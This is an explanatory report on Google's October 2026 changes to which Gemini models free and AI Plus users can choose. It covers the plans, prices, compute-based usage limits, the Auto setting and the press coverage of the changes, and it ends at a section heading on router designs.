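# Google's October 2026 limits on Gemini models for free and AI Plus users

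## Which plans and models does the Gemini app offer?

Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. In October 2026, it restricted which models people can use in the chatbot on the free plan and on AI Plus, its cheapest paid plan. On October 9, it began moving free users to Auto, a setting in which Gemini, not the user, picks the model for each prompt. It also told AI Plus subscribers that they would lose access to Pro, the most capable model on the menu, and that it would email them the date.

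The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, which runs on the web and on phones. It had over 900 million monthly users in May 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Neural Expressive’ redesign, 3.5 Flash, 24/7 Spark agent* (2026). Anyone with a Google account can use it for free, or "without a plan" in Google's wording. Google also sells three subscriptions, which from cheapest to most expensive are AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra.

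A plan affects both model access, meaning which models a person may choose, and the usage limit, meaning how much a person may do in a given time before Gemini stops them or moves them to a smaller model. The October notice concerned model access. Despite the similar names, the AI Pro plan and the Pro model are separate, and for most of 2026 people could use the Pro model without paying for AI Pro.

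### Models, tokens and effort levels

A model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, which a company adjusts by training it on text, images and other data. When someone types a prompt, the app sends it to a data center, where the model generates a reply one token, often part of a word, at a time. Each token takes computation, and a bigger model generally needs more of it per token.

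Google offers several sizes because larger models take longer to answer and cost more to run, and simple tasks don't need them. Someone who wants an email shortened gains little from a model that can work through a hard proof. As a rough guide to the difference in cost, Google charges software developers three times as much for a token of output from 3.6 Flash, a mid-sized model, as for one from the smaller 3.5 Flash-Lite.

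Tokens also measure a model's context window, which is how much material it can take into account at once. Google's help page on plan limits equates a window of 1 million tokens with about 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code. At that rate, 128,000 tokens come to roughly 190 pages and 32,000 to just under 50. If a user uploads more than the window holds, the answer may miss details or connections in the files.

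Gemini models can also reason before they answer. The model first generates tokens of intermediate work, in which it might split a problem into steps, try an approach and check the result, and then it writes the reply. This tends to help with mathematics, programming and other multi-step problems. It does little for a simple factual question, and it always takes extra time and computing.

The effort level (low, medium or high) sets how much of this work the model does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a technical summary of that model, describes adjustable thinking as a way to control the mix of quality, cost and delay. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026) explains that 3.8 Flash takes extra reasoning steps and calls on tools repeatedly for complex tasks, so it may use more tokens, especially at higher effort levels. Google advises developers who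 need to reduce computing use to lower the effort level or stay on the previous version.

Model and effort level are separate choices, and a small model at high effort may do more work on a question than a larger one at low effort. Google's developer guide, *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*, lists the default effort as medium for 3.6 Flash and minimal for 3.5 Flash-Lite, but the app may use different defaults. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported that Google was giving effort levels to everyone in the app at the same time as it removed free users' choice of model.

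Deep Think goes beyond the ordinary effort levels by reasoning in repeated rounds and exploring several hypotheses in parallel. An answer generally takes a few minutes. Google released the Gemini 3 version to AI Ultra subscribers in December 2025.

### Flash-Lite, Flash and the Pro model

Google's help page on choosing a model describes the three sizes by purpose. Flash-Lite is a fast model for everyday jobs such as summarizing and brainstorming. Flash balances speed against reasoning and handles both simple and complex problems. Google calls Pro its most advanced model and recommends it for hard mathematics and programming. Pro also analyzes files, images and video in more depth, and it generally takes longer to answer.

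Older guides to the app use different names for the menu options. In December 2025 the menu offered "Fast", "Thinking" and "Pro", and the first two both used Gemini 3 Flash. Google now describes Flash-Lite in almost the same words it used for Fast, so the quick option has changed from a Flash model to a Flash-Lite model.

Each size also has a version number, and Google updates the sizes at different times. These are the 2026 releases that matter for October:

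| Version | Release | Who got it in the Gemini app |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 3.1 Pro | February 19 | Everyone, with higher usage limits on AI Pro and AI Ultra |
| 3.5 Flash | May 19 | Everyone |
| 3.6 Flash | July 21 | Everyone |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | App users (no plan specified) |
| 3.7 Flash | August | AI Pro and AI Ultra, only through the Spark agent |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2 | AI Pro and AI Ultra |

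At the start of October, the Flash models a person could use depended on their plan. Google's *Release Notes* for the app record that 3.6 Flash went to all users worldwide. Google then released two more versions in quick succession and limited both to its more expensive plans. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, individuals could use that model only with AI Pro or AI Ultra, and only through Spark, an agent in the app that carries out tasks for users. The 3.8 Flash announcement names the same two plans, but for the whole app rather than only Spark.

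That leaves free and AI Plus users on 3.6 Flash. This is an inference by elimination, since Google announced who got the newer models but not who didn't. A version in between is unlikely, because Google described 3.8 Flash as its third Flash release in six weeks, and 3.6 Flash launched six weeks before September 2. Google could have opened 3.8 Flash to everyone later in September, but neither launch post mentions such a plan.

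*Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) said that free users would have access only to 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the version number is probably a slip. 9to5Google had reported in July that the newer 3.5 Flash-Lite was available in the app from the day it was released, and Google's developer guide treats 3.1 Flash-Lite as the model to upgrade from.

The Pro model was clearly still 3.1 Pro. In July Google was testing a 3.5 Pro with partners and promised a broad release when it was ready. By October 5, Mehta reported, Google was testing a Gemini 4 model called Argon, and 3.1 Pro was still the latest advanced reasoning model it had released. The most capable size on the menu was therefore the oldest, by about five months. A higher number on a Flash model means that it is newer, not larger. A newer Flash model may still be able to replace an older Pro model, and Google's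 developer guide includes 3.1 Pro among the models whose users might switch to 3.6 Flash.

### The four plans and their prices

The table lists US monthly prices and the main benefits other than model choice. The AI Plus and AI Pro prices are from June 2026, and the AI Ultra price and context windows are from May.

| Plan | Price a month | Context window | Storage and other benefits |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
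| Free plan | $0 | 32,000 tokens | No added storage |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | 128,000 tokens | 400 GB of storage; video generation; a daily summary of mail and calendar; more use of the research tool NotebookLM |
| AI Pro | Just under $20 | 1 million tokens | Expanded storage; YouTube Premium Lite; Gemini inside Gmail and Docs; the Spark agent in supported countries |
| AI Ultra | From $100 | 1 million tokens | 20 TB of storage; YouTube Premium; Deep Think; the Spark agent |

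The AI Pro figure comes from PhoneArena's *Google AI Plus drops to $4.99*, which reported in June that Google had not changed the prices of its two more expensive plans. Google's help page on cancelling lists the benefits a subscriber loses, including extra storage, support from Google staff and YouTube Premium Lite. The list seems to describe AI Pro, since AI Ultra includes the full YouTube Premium. AI Ultra comes in two versions with different usage limits, and the cheaper one costs $100.

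After the October change, an AI Plus subscriber who wants to keep the Pro model has to move to AI Pro, which costs about four times as much each month. AI Pro also has a context window about eight times as large, along with other extras.

### How AI Plus came to cost $4.99

Google launched AI Plus a little over a year ago, first in Indonesia, where it cost 75,000 rupiah a month in September 2025, according to *Google Unveils “AI Plus” Subscription*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). On September 23, Google extended it to 40 more countries. Shah (2025), in *Google AI Plus — our newest AI plan — is now available*, presented it as a way for more people to do more with Google's AI for less money. Google then launched it in India at 399 rupees a month, or 199 rupees a month for a new subscriber's first six months, according to its post *Do more with AI for less*.

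Google launched AI Plus in the United States in January 2026. It cost $7.99 a month with 200 GB of storage, and new subscribers paid half price for their first two months. Subscribers could share the benefits with up to five family members. Google also said in its launch post that people already paying for 2 TB of storage through Google One, its storage subscription, would get these benefits at no extra charge.

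On June 8, 2026, Google cut the US price of AI Plus from $7.99 to $4.99, or about 38%, and doubled the storage to 400 GB. 9to5Google's *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump* (2026) covered the change the same day. Google announced the loss of the Pro model about four months later.

AI Plus had included Google's most capable model size, Pro, from the start. The Indonesian plan came with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Indian and American launch posts both listed Gemini 3 Pro at or near the top of the benefits. Engadget's *Google cuts the price of its AI Plus plan* described the American plan as a cheaper way to get Gemini 3 Pro, the image model Nano Banana Pro and the report-writing feature Deep Research, but with tighter usage limits than AI Pro. Google also gave every app user Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so AI Plus subscribers were paying for more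 use of the Pro model than free users had, along with storage and the other extras.

### Other ways to use Gemini

Other Google products use the same model names but have different rules. Software developers access Gemini through a separate service, the Gemini API, and the AI Studio website. They specify a model in each request and pay by the token. In that service, 3.8 Flash is the newest Flash model, and 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite are still available as the previous generation. The models listed for a consumer plan in the Gemini app don't affect which models a developer can call.

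Work and school accounts are separate as well. An employer or school provides them, usually under the terms of Google Workspace, the company's package of office software. AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra are plans for personal accounts, and Google's help page on choosing a plan and a model refers people with a work or school account to separate guidance. Someone who has both a personal and a work account may therefore see different models in each. The data rules also differ. According to Google's help page on work and school accounts, human reviewers don't read the chats, and Google doesn't use them to improve its models.

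## What did Google change in October 2026, and for whom?

Google set its restrictions to begin on October 9 for free users and November 13 for AI Plus subscribers. It also changed the effort setting for everyone and promised Deep Think to AI Pro subscribers.

| Plan | What users could choose before | What they can choose after | Date of the change |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Free plan | Flash-Lite, Flash and probably a limited amount of the Pro model | Auto only | October 9 |
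| AI Plus | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro model | Flash-Lite, Flash | November 13 |
| AI Pro | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro model | The same models, plus Deep Think | No date given for Deep Think |
| AI Ultra | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro model, Deep Think | No change | None |

Reports disagree about whether free users could choose the Pro model before October 9. Google's table listed Flash-Lite, not Auto, as what free users would have afterwards.

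### The support page

Google disclosed the change on a support page. *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access* (Li, 2026) reported on Saturday, October 3, that Google had updated the page that week. Free users therefore had less than two weeks' notice, and only if they read the page or the press coverage.

Google had used the same page in May to explain its new compute-based limits. In that version, Google listed the Pro model only as one of several things that use up a person's allowance faster, and did not mention plans losing models.

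On October 4, HelenTech, a Japanese site that covers Google products, published the full table of new access limits in *Gemini アプリ、10 月 9 日から無料プランは Flash-Lite のみに。AI Plus は Pro が利用不可に*. Under the new limits, people without a plan could use only Flash-Lite, and AI Plus subscribers could use Flash-Lite and Flash. Subscribers to the two more expensive plans could use both of those models and Pro. According to HelenTech, the limits would take effect on October 9 for free users, and Google would email AI Plus subscribers their date.

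Google's table gave model sizes without version numbers. TechRadar's *If you're on the free or Plus tiers for Google AI* listed the versions the same day as 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro. This supports the inference that AI Plus subscribers were using 3.6 Flash at the time. The list also matches the body of Mehta's article, which gives 3.5 Flash-Lite, while the summary gives 3.1 Flash-Lite.

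### Could free users choose the Pro model before October 9?

On May 26, people without a plan could probably use 3.1 Pro, though not for many prompts. Google's help page on plan limits listed "Basic access" to the model for them that day. AI Plus subscribers had up to 30 Pro prompts a day, AI Pro subscribers 100 and AI Ultra subscribers 500. "Basic access" must have meant at least some use of the model, because the same table has a dash for features a plan lacks, such as Deep Think on every plan below AI Ultra.

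Those daily numbers were part of the system Google was replacing that month. However, the new limits don't seem to have blocked free users from the models. On August 24, Google's page on choosing a model still listed Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, and the only condition it listed for switching between them was signing in.

The best evidence that free users had no Pro model is on the same August page. In its section on cancelling a plan, Google warned that people who cancel can't start new chats with Pro or continue old ones. But the warning comes under the words "Gemini app in Pro", in a list of what seem to be AI Pro benefits, so "Pro" may refer to the plan, not the model. The warning could also be older text that Google hadn't updated.

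HelenTech reported on October 4 that free users would no longer be able to choose Flash or Pro, and TechRadar also reported that they were losing both. Six days later, *Gemini アプリ、無料ユーザーは「自動モード」のみに。回答の深さを選ぶ 3 段階も追加*, by the same HelenTech author, named only Flash-Lite and Flash as models that free users had previously been able to choose. The two HelenTech articles are compatible because the Japanese sentence joins the names with や, a particle that usually introduces examples, not a complete list.

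Users may well have had different experiences, because Google reserved the right to change limits without notice and could restrict people without AI Pro or AI Ultra first when capacity ran short. A free user might have been able to use the Pro model on a quiet day but reached the limit almost immediately on a busy one.

### The new menu on October 9

Li reported on the evening of October 9, California time, that free users could no longer switch models manually and that Auto was their only official option. HelenTech's author found the same on a personal account the next day. Auto was also the default setting.

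Under Auto, most prompts go to Flash-Lite, but Gemini may send a prompt that needs deeper reasoning to Flash or Pro. The headline of Moon (2026), *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9*, is therefore too strong. Free users can no longer choose those models, but they may still get answers from them. Losing that choice matters to someone who regularly picked Flash for programming, for example.

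Moon had good reason to write that headline on October 6, because Google's table at the time showed Flash and Pro as unavailable on the free plan, with no allowance for Auto. Google may have changed its plan in the following days, or the table may always have shown only the model that free users would get most of the time. Google doesn't appear to have explained the difference.

The effort levels introduced at the same time replaced a setting called Extended thinking, as GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) also reported. In June, Android Authority reported that free and paying users could choose between "Standard" and "Extended" thinking. By late July, the menu showed only "Extended Thinking" (Android Authority, 2026), so users could ask for more reasoning than usual but had no separate option for the standard amount.

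Users got finer control, with a choice of low, medium and high levels. HelenTech's screen described low as quick and efficient, medium as balanced and high as thorough. The Japanese labels for low and high were words used for prices, presumably because of a translation error. Google already offered the same levels in AI Studio and in Antigravity, its programming tool. Higher levels use up more of a user's limit.

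Google no longer lets free users choose the model, but it has improved the control they use to ask for more work on a hard question.

These changes applied to personal accounts. HelenTech reported on October 10 that they hadn't yet reached Workspace accounts. It had earlier been unable to determine whether Google planned similar changes for Workspace.

### Deep Think on AI Pro

AI Pro subscribers were due to gain access to Deep Think, according to Google's updated support page. In May, Google offered it only on AI Ultra, with up to 10 prompts a day and a context window of 192,000 tokens. With the change, the cheapest plan that includes Deep Think would cost roughly a fifth as much as before.

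It is less clear when AI Pro subscribers would get Deep Think, or how much they could use it. HelenTech noted on October 4 that Google had given no date for this part of the change. AI Ultra's limit of 10 prompts a day is a poor guide because it comes from the older system of daily limits. Google said in its May notice that using Deep Think may make users reach their limit faster, and AI Pro has a much smaller allowance than AI Ultra.

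Some reports omitted or barely mentioned this addition. Mehta's summary says AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers "get the same perks as before", although the article later mentions a Deep Think option for both plans. Li put the addition in the headline on October 3.

### When AI Plus subscribers lose the Pro model

In mid-October, AI Plus subscribers learned that they would lose access to Pro models on November 13. *Gemini AI Plus subscribers will lose access to Pro models next month* (Romero, 2026) reported on October 14 that Google had begun emailing them. *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026) described a copy of the email that a subscriber had posted on Reddit, and *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13* (Bhatia, 2026) gave the same date. The first subscribers to get the email had about 30 days' notice, considerably more than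 free users had.

Google wrote in an email that from November 13, only people on AI Pro or a higher plan could select Pro models in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions with AI. HelenTech's account of the support page had covered only the app, so the email seems to have widened the change, or at least made its extent clearer. Subscribers losing access would keep their old conversations with the Pro model but have to continue them with a different one.

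Google also told subscribers in the email that they would still have its "latest" Flash and Flash-Lite models. That seems to conflict with the September launch of 3.8 Flash, which Google announced only for AI Pro and AI Ultra. Google may have opened 3.8 Flash to AI Plus by the time it sent the email, or "latest" may have meant the latest version included in the plan. The wording alone doesn't show that AI Plus subscribers had 3.8 Flash.

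Several news reports had already given October 9 as the date for both groups, including TechRadar on October 4 and Mehta and MobileSyrup's *Google limits free and AI Plus access to some Gemini models* (2026) on October 5. These writers probably applied the support page's one date to every change listed there. HelenTech had read the same page but treated the two groups separately, and Google's email later confirmed that reading.

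Two later articles treated the Pro model as already gone from AI Plus. One, *予告通り。「Gemini」AIモデル/使用量上限変更適用* (石井, 2026) on the Japanese blog Jetstream, reported that the change had taken effect for free and AI Plus users on October 9. The post went up at 2:38 that morning in Japan, when it was still October 8 in California, and more than a day before Li reported the new menu. It also listed Flash-Lite instead of Auto for free users. The article was probably based on Google's notice, not on what the app showed.

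The other was Hawkins (2026), *Your Google Subscription Just Lost Most Of Its Value*, published on October 13. Hawkins wrote that AI Plus "used to" offer the Pro models, but the date in Google's email was still a month away, so someone who subscribed to AI Plus that week should still have been able to select the Pro model.

The mistake also affected how Sharma presented the email. Google had never set October 9 as the date for AI Plus subscribers, so the email had no change in timing to explain. But Sharma wrote that the restrictions were initially due on October 9 and that the email didn't explain the change. Readers could easily conclude that Google had given these subscribers an extra month.

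### What has happened since

On November 9, the Ukrainian report *Google прибирає доступ до Pro-моделей із дешевої підписки Gemini* (InternetUA, 2026) repeated the November 13 date and added that Google had neither explained the decision nor announced compensation for existing subscribers. On November 13, *Entenda o que assinantes perdem com o fim do Gemini Pro* (França, 2026) told Brazilian readers that Google "will" remove the Pro models from AI Plus, in both the app and AI Mode. The plan therefore still stood that morning, and it also applied to subscribers outside the United States.

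There seem to be no reports from after November 13 confirming the cut, and there is no sign that Google postponed or reversed it. Google most likely went ahead as planned, since the date in the email stayed the same for a month and news sites in several countries repeated it. AI Plus subscribers can check by opening the model menu. Google doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the AI Plus change beyond the support page and the email.

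Google's October table may no longer be a complete guide to what each plan includes, because Google has since released models whose names don't contain the sizes used in the table ("Flash-Lite", "Flash" and "Pro"). It began releasing Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers on October 13, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon*. By December 3 it had also released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*. HelenTech noted on October 4 that Google hadn't made clear whether Argon counted as a Pro model, and the same uncertainty now applies to the newer models.

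## Did the usage limits get stricter too?

Google doesn't appear to have changed the usage limits in October, only which models people could choose. Those limits dated from May 2026, when Google switched from counting prompts to measuring the computing work each request takes.

The ratios between the plans' usage limits stayed the same. In May, Google set the AI Plus limit at twice the free plan's and the AI Pro limit at four times the free plan's. On October 4, *Gemini 免費版 10/9 起只剩 Flash-Lite* (pseric, 2026), a Taiwanese guide to the new rules, gave the same multiples alongside the new list of models. As Sharma described it, the email to AI Plus subscribers later that month was about losing the Pro model, not about a smaller allowance. Some coverage blurred the difference between the two, such as Mehta's, which described Google as "going after limits again".

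An unannounced cut is harder to rule out, because Google publishes the limits only as multiples, not as absolute figures. It could cut every plan's allowance by a fifth without changing its table. The app shows usage as a percentage, so the only sign would be that the same task used a larger share of the allowance than before.

### How the limits have worked since May

Google announced the current system at I/O, its developer conference, on May 19. Li reports in *Gemini app now has compute-based usage limits* that the system replaced daily prompt limits with a measure Google calls "compute-used". Google's support page gave May 17 as the start date, but its email to subscribers gave May 20. The new limits apply only to people aged 18 or over.

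Each request uses up part of an allowance, and the amount depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features involved and the length of the chat. A question generally uses more of the allowance at the end of a long conversation than at the start of a new one, because the model takes the earlier messages into account whenever it replies. Google warns that images, video, music, Deep Research, the Pro model, extended thinking and Deep Think use up the allowance faster.

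The allowance refills every five hours, and any unused part is lost. All usage also counts towards a weekly limit. Once a person reaches that limit, the five-hour refills stop until the new week starts.

Android Authority's *The fastest way to hit Google AI Pro limits* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of the usage limit different tasks use up. In June, the writer tried several tasks on an AI Pro subscription, using both 3.5 Flash and the Pro model, and watched the usage percentage rise.

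| Task | Share of the five-hour allowance on AI Pro |
| :--- | :--- |
| One image | 1% to 2% |
| Planning, writing and reviewing a phone app over several prompts | 4% |
| First analysis of a 250-page PDF | 7% with Flash, 5% with the Pro model |
| Each further question about the PDF | 1% with Flash, 5% with the Pro model |
| 10 to 15 questions in a notebook containing several large spreadsheets | 61% |
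| One ten-second video | 20% to 25% |

In one writer's test, ordinary chat used very little of the limit. The amount of material Gemini had to read often mattered more than the choice of model. Pro used less of the limit than Flash on the first pass through a PDF, but Flash did better once the writer asked a second question. The figures were rounded to whole percentages, and usage has probably changed since. Google says that 3.6 Flash, which replaced 3.5 Flash in July, uses fewer tokens.

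In the test, a session that used 86% of the five-hour allowance also used 5% of the weekly one. This suggests that the weekly allowance was worth about 17 full five-hour allowances, though a week has nearly 34 five-hour periods. Someone who used three full allowances a day would run out on the sixth day, while someone who used one a day would not reach the weekly limit.

### What the multiples are worth

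Google gives AI Ultra's usage limit as 5 or 20 times the AI Pro limit, depending on the version. AI Pro's limit is itself four times the free limit, so AI Ultra's is 20 or 80 times the free limit.

| Plan | Allowance compared with the free plan | US price a month | Price for each free-sized allowance |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Free plan | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Plus | 2 | $4.99 | $2.50 |
| AI Pro | 4 | $19.99 | $5.00 |
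| AI Ultra, cheaper version | 20 | $99.99 | $5.00 |
| AI Ultra, more expensive version | 80 | $200 | $2.50 |

If a request uses the same amount of quota on every plan, one that uses 5% of an AI Pro allowance would use 10% on AI Plus and 20% on the free plan.

AI Plus is good value by this measure. It was already cheaper per unit of use than AI Pro before the June price cut, and some subscribers complained about that in May. But the comparison leaves out storage and the other extras, and it treats all use as equally valuable. From November 13, AI Plus subscribers were due to keep their double allowance but no longer be able to use it on the Pro model.

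Android Authority reports that each family member sharing an AI Pro plan gets a separate usage limit, so a family can get more total usage than the table shows.

### The daily limits before May

In 2025, Google capped the number of prompts users could send each day. Android Central's *Google breaks down Gemini’s daily limits for prompts and image creation* reported that free users could send five a day to 2.5 Pro, then the most capable model, while AI Pro subscribers could send 100 and AI Ultra subscribers 500. In spring 2026, AI Plus subscribers had 30 Pro prompts a day. They also had 90 a day with the "Thinking" option, while AI Pro subscribers had 300 and AI Ultra subscribers 1,500.

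Many features used to have their own limits, so making a video didn't reduce the number of Pro prompts a subscriber had left. On AI Plus, Google allowed up to 12 Deep Research reports, 50 new images and two videos a day. Under the compute-based system, chat, files, images and video all draw on the same allowance, so an AI Pro subscriber who makes two short videos may have only half of it left for everything else.

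Before May, Google set limits of "up to" a certain number of prompts and warned that long prompts, large files and long conversations could reduce that number. The limits therefore already depended partly on how much computing a request needed, though users had a rough number to plan around.

Whether the new limits are stricter depends on how someone uses Gemini. At 5% of the five-hour allowance per question, an AI Pro subscriber asking the Pro model about a long PDF could ask 20 questions before running out, or roughly 340 a week. The old limit allowed up to 700 Pro prompts a week, so the allowance for this kind of work may have fallen by about half. Someone asking short questions could easily have gained, since ordinary chat used so little of the allowance in the same test.

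The gaps between the plans also narrowed. AI Pro subscribers had 20 times as many Pro prompts as free users in 2025, and more than three times as many as AI Plus subscribers in early 2026. They now have four times the allowance of free users and twice that of AI Plus subscribers. These multiples don't show whether Google gave more to the cheaper plans or less to AI Pro, but the complaints in May suggest that it gave less to AI Pro.

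### The complaints in May and Google's corrections

Subscribers began complaining within days. Quartz (2026) reported that some had reached their limits after a handful of prompts. 3.5 Flash, which Google launched the same week, was part of the problem. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini’s new usage limits are live, and users already seem frustrated* (2026), it used far more computing power than the previous Flash model, and a single prompt could take several percent of a five-hour allowance.

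Others objected to how Google presented the change. Google told AI Pro subscribers by email that they would "enjoy a 4x higher usage limit than non-subscribers". Subscribers wanted to know how their new limit compared with their old one, but the email compared it only with the free plan's.

On May 29, Josh Woodward, the Google executive in charge of the Gemini app, announced several fixes. The most important for heavy users was a cap on how much of the allowance a single prompt to 3.1 Pro could use. *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (Li, 2026) explained that complex prompts with large files had been draining people's allowances. Google didn't say how high the cap was. In Android Authority's test with the Pro model, the first PDF analysis and the later questions each used 5% of the allowance. That would fit a cap of about 5%, but the writer tried too few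 prompts to confirm it.

Woodward also said that failed requests wouldn't count, and promised a more detailed breakdown of usage. Google fixed a bug that let one or two videos made with its Omni model use up some users' allowances, and it doubled the number of Omni videos AI Ultra subscribers could make. These were improvements, but Google kept the compute-based system. It has since extended the system to Gemini Notebook, where the change was due to start in September, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini Notebook switching to compute-based usage limits, like Gemini app*.

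### Do Flash-Lite prompts count towards the limit?

Prompts to 3.1 Flash-Lite stopped counting toward the usage limits in May. Li quoted Google as saying they were now "free and won't count against your quota". Thurrott's *Google tweaks Gemini’s new usage limits after listening to feedback* (2026) quoted Woodward's slightly less definite wording, "should be free", but Quartz also understood the change as a full exemption.

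This has mattered much more since October than it did in May, because Auto sends most free users' prompts to Flash-Lite. If the exemption still applies, most use of the free plan doesn't count towards the limit. Free users would then use up their allowance only when Gemini sent a prompt to a larger model, or perhaps when they used a feature such as image generation.

Google doesn't appear to have confirmed or withdrawn the exemption since, but there are reasons to doubt that it still applies unchanged. Woodward's announcement concerned 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the app has since moved to 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google also hadn't added the exemption to its support page by late June. And honoring it cost Google less when free users could choose Flash instead.

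On the other hand, Google moves people to a smaller model when they reach their limit, which only works if they can use that model with no allowance left. Flash-Lite must therefore be exempt or have a separate limit. Free users can get an idea of which by sending a series of simple prompts and checking whether their usage percentage rises.

### What happens at the limit

Reaching the limit doesn't necessarily end the conversation. Google said in May that people who reached their cap on its biggest models would move to smaller, faster ones. The app normally saves a person's choice of model but overrides it when they reach the cap. Under the earlier system, subscribers who ran out of Pro prompts could continue the same chat with the "Fast" option. Google didn't specify whether people also move to a smaller model after reaching the weekly limit.

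Free users may now find the difference hard to notice, because most of their prompts go to the smallest model anyway. They would mainly lose the occasional answer from Flash or the Pro model. AI Plus subscribers could lose more, since they can still choose Flash for every prompt until they reach their limit.

Free and AI Plus users can't buy more use, because Google sells extra AI credits only to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. It sells them in amounts such as 2,500, 5,000 or 20,000, but not in Japan. In a family group, only the person who manages the plan can buy them. As of June, the credits worked in Antigravity and in Flow, Google's video tool, but not in the Gemini app.

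Google said in May that credits would come to the app "soon". ARY News' *How Google Gemini new compute limits affect heavy AI users* (2026) described them as an option in the app too for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. Google doesn't seem to have announced a launch since. A free or AI Plus user who reaches the limit can therefore wait, continue with a smaller model or move to a more expensive plan.

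### An example with invented numbers

A smaller model can make the same allowance last longer. As a made-up example, suppose the free plan allows 100 units every five hours, a Flash prompt uses 5 units, and a Flash-Lite prompt uses 1 unit normally and 8 at high effort.

| How someone uses the 100 units | Average cost of a prompt | Prompts before the limit |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Flash for everything | 5 | 20 |
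| Flash-Lite for everything | 1 | 100 |
| Flash-Lite for nine prompts in ten, Flash for the rest | 1.4 | 71 |
| Flash-Lite at high effort for everything | 8 | 12 |
| The same nine-to-one mix, with Flash-Lite exempt | 0.5 | 200 |

Someone who switches from using Flash for everything to the nine-to-one mix gets more than three times as many prompts. But if they respond to weaker answers by setting Flash-Lite to high effort every time, they get only 12 prompts, fewer than they had with Flash. They also save nothing on a question that takes Flash-Lite five attempts to answer, because five tries use as much of the limit as one with Flash.

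If Flash-Lite is exempt, effort matters only for prompts that go to a larger model. The 100 units then cover 20 Flash prompts, and the other 180 prompts use no units.

The same arithmetic applies to AI Plus, which would come with 200 units. If a Pro prompt used 20 units, a subscriber could send ten Pro prompts or 40 Flash prompts. Subscribers can no longer choose Pro, so the allowance would last longer for those who had been using it, but that hardly helps anyone who subscribed for that model.

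The real ratios could be quite different. Developers pay three times as much for output from 3.6 Flash as from 3.5 Flash-Lite, but five times as much for the text the model reads. A 5-to-1 ratio is therefore plausible, but Google hasn't said that it uses developer prices to calculate usage in the app.

### The reported cut for AI Ultra in December

The clearest sign of stricter limits since October comes from AI Ultra. After the allowances reset on December 1, subscribers noticed that they were running out sooner. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) describes the measurements of one user, who converted their usage into units based on Google's developer rates. By this measure, the weekly allowance on the more expensive version of AI Ultra fell roughly 40%, from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300. The allowance on the cheaper version fell to 325.

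The same user found that the five-hour limit no longer stopped people from working. It only spread out the load on Google's machines, so a subscriber could use up the weekly allowance much faster than before.

Two other changes may explain part of the drop. Google's introductory discount on Gemini 4 Carbon ended on November 30. If Carbon had used less of the allowance during the discount, the return to the normal rate would look like a cut to someone who valued every token at the standard rate throughout. McNeal also reported that Google had removed 3.8 Flash and Argon, leaving subscribers with models that use more tokens. An allowance would then run out sooner even if its size hadn't changed.

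It isn't clear whether any of this affects the cheaper plans. If Google still sets the AI Ultra limits at 5 and 20 times the AI Pro limit, a 40% cut to AI Ultra implies the same cut to AI Pro, and probably to AI Plus and the free plan. If Google cut only AI Ultra, the cheaper version of AI Ultra now has about three times the AI Pro limit instead of five. That seems more likely, because the complaints came from AI Ultra subscribers. Many of them were also using Antigravity, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*, and that tool has a separate usage limit from the Gemini app.

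## How does Auto choose a model for free users?

Auto chooses a model for each prompt, usually Flash-Lite but sometimes Flash or the Pro model. Google doesn't appear to have explained how Auto recognizes a prompt that needs a larger model.

This description comes mainly from press reports. PCWPlus' *Az ingyenes Geminiben a Google kiveszi a kezedből az irányítást*, a Hungarian article from October 11, gives the same account as HelenTech did the day before. Both writers were probably paraphrasing the same Google text, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would be. Both wrote that harder prompts "may" go to a larger model, which suggests that Google's wording was no firmer. Free users have no guarantee of ever getting an answer from the Pro model.

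Auto chooses a model for each prompt, so different models can answer different messages in the same conversation. A follow-up question such as "Why does the second step work?" looks easy on its own, but it may refer to a long proof from earlier in the chat. Auto would need to consider the earlier messages to judge the question's difficulty correctly, and Google hasn't said whether Auto does this.

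Auto probably can't use Google's newest models for free users, since Li reported the release of Gemini 4 Argon only for the two more expensive plans.

### Do paying users have Auto?

Subscribers can choose models themselves, but it isn't clear whether they also have Auto. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* didn't list Auto in August, so it was probably new in October.

The question matters most for AI Plus subscribers. If they don't have Auto, or if their version can't use the Pro model, free users could sometimes get answers from a model that these paying subscribers can't use. Hawkins wrote in October that free users would still get Pro for prompts that Gemini classified as needing it, while AI Plus subscribers would lose it entirely.

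Hawkins may be right, but Google's statements can be read another way. The email to AI Plus subscribers was about who could *select* Pro models, which doesn't rule out Auto using one for them. The table on the support page doesn't show which reading is correct either, since it listed the Pro model as unavailable on the free plan too.

Even if Hawkins is right, AI Plus is the better plan for most hard questions, because Auto may not send a free user's prompt to a model larger than Flash-Lite.

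### Two ways to build a router

Engineers call this kind of automatic choice routing, and the program that makes it a router. There are two main designs.

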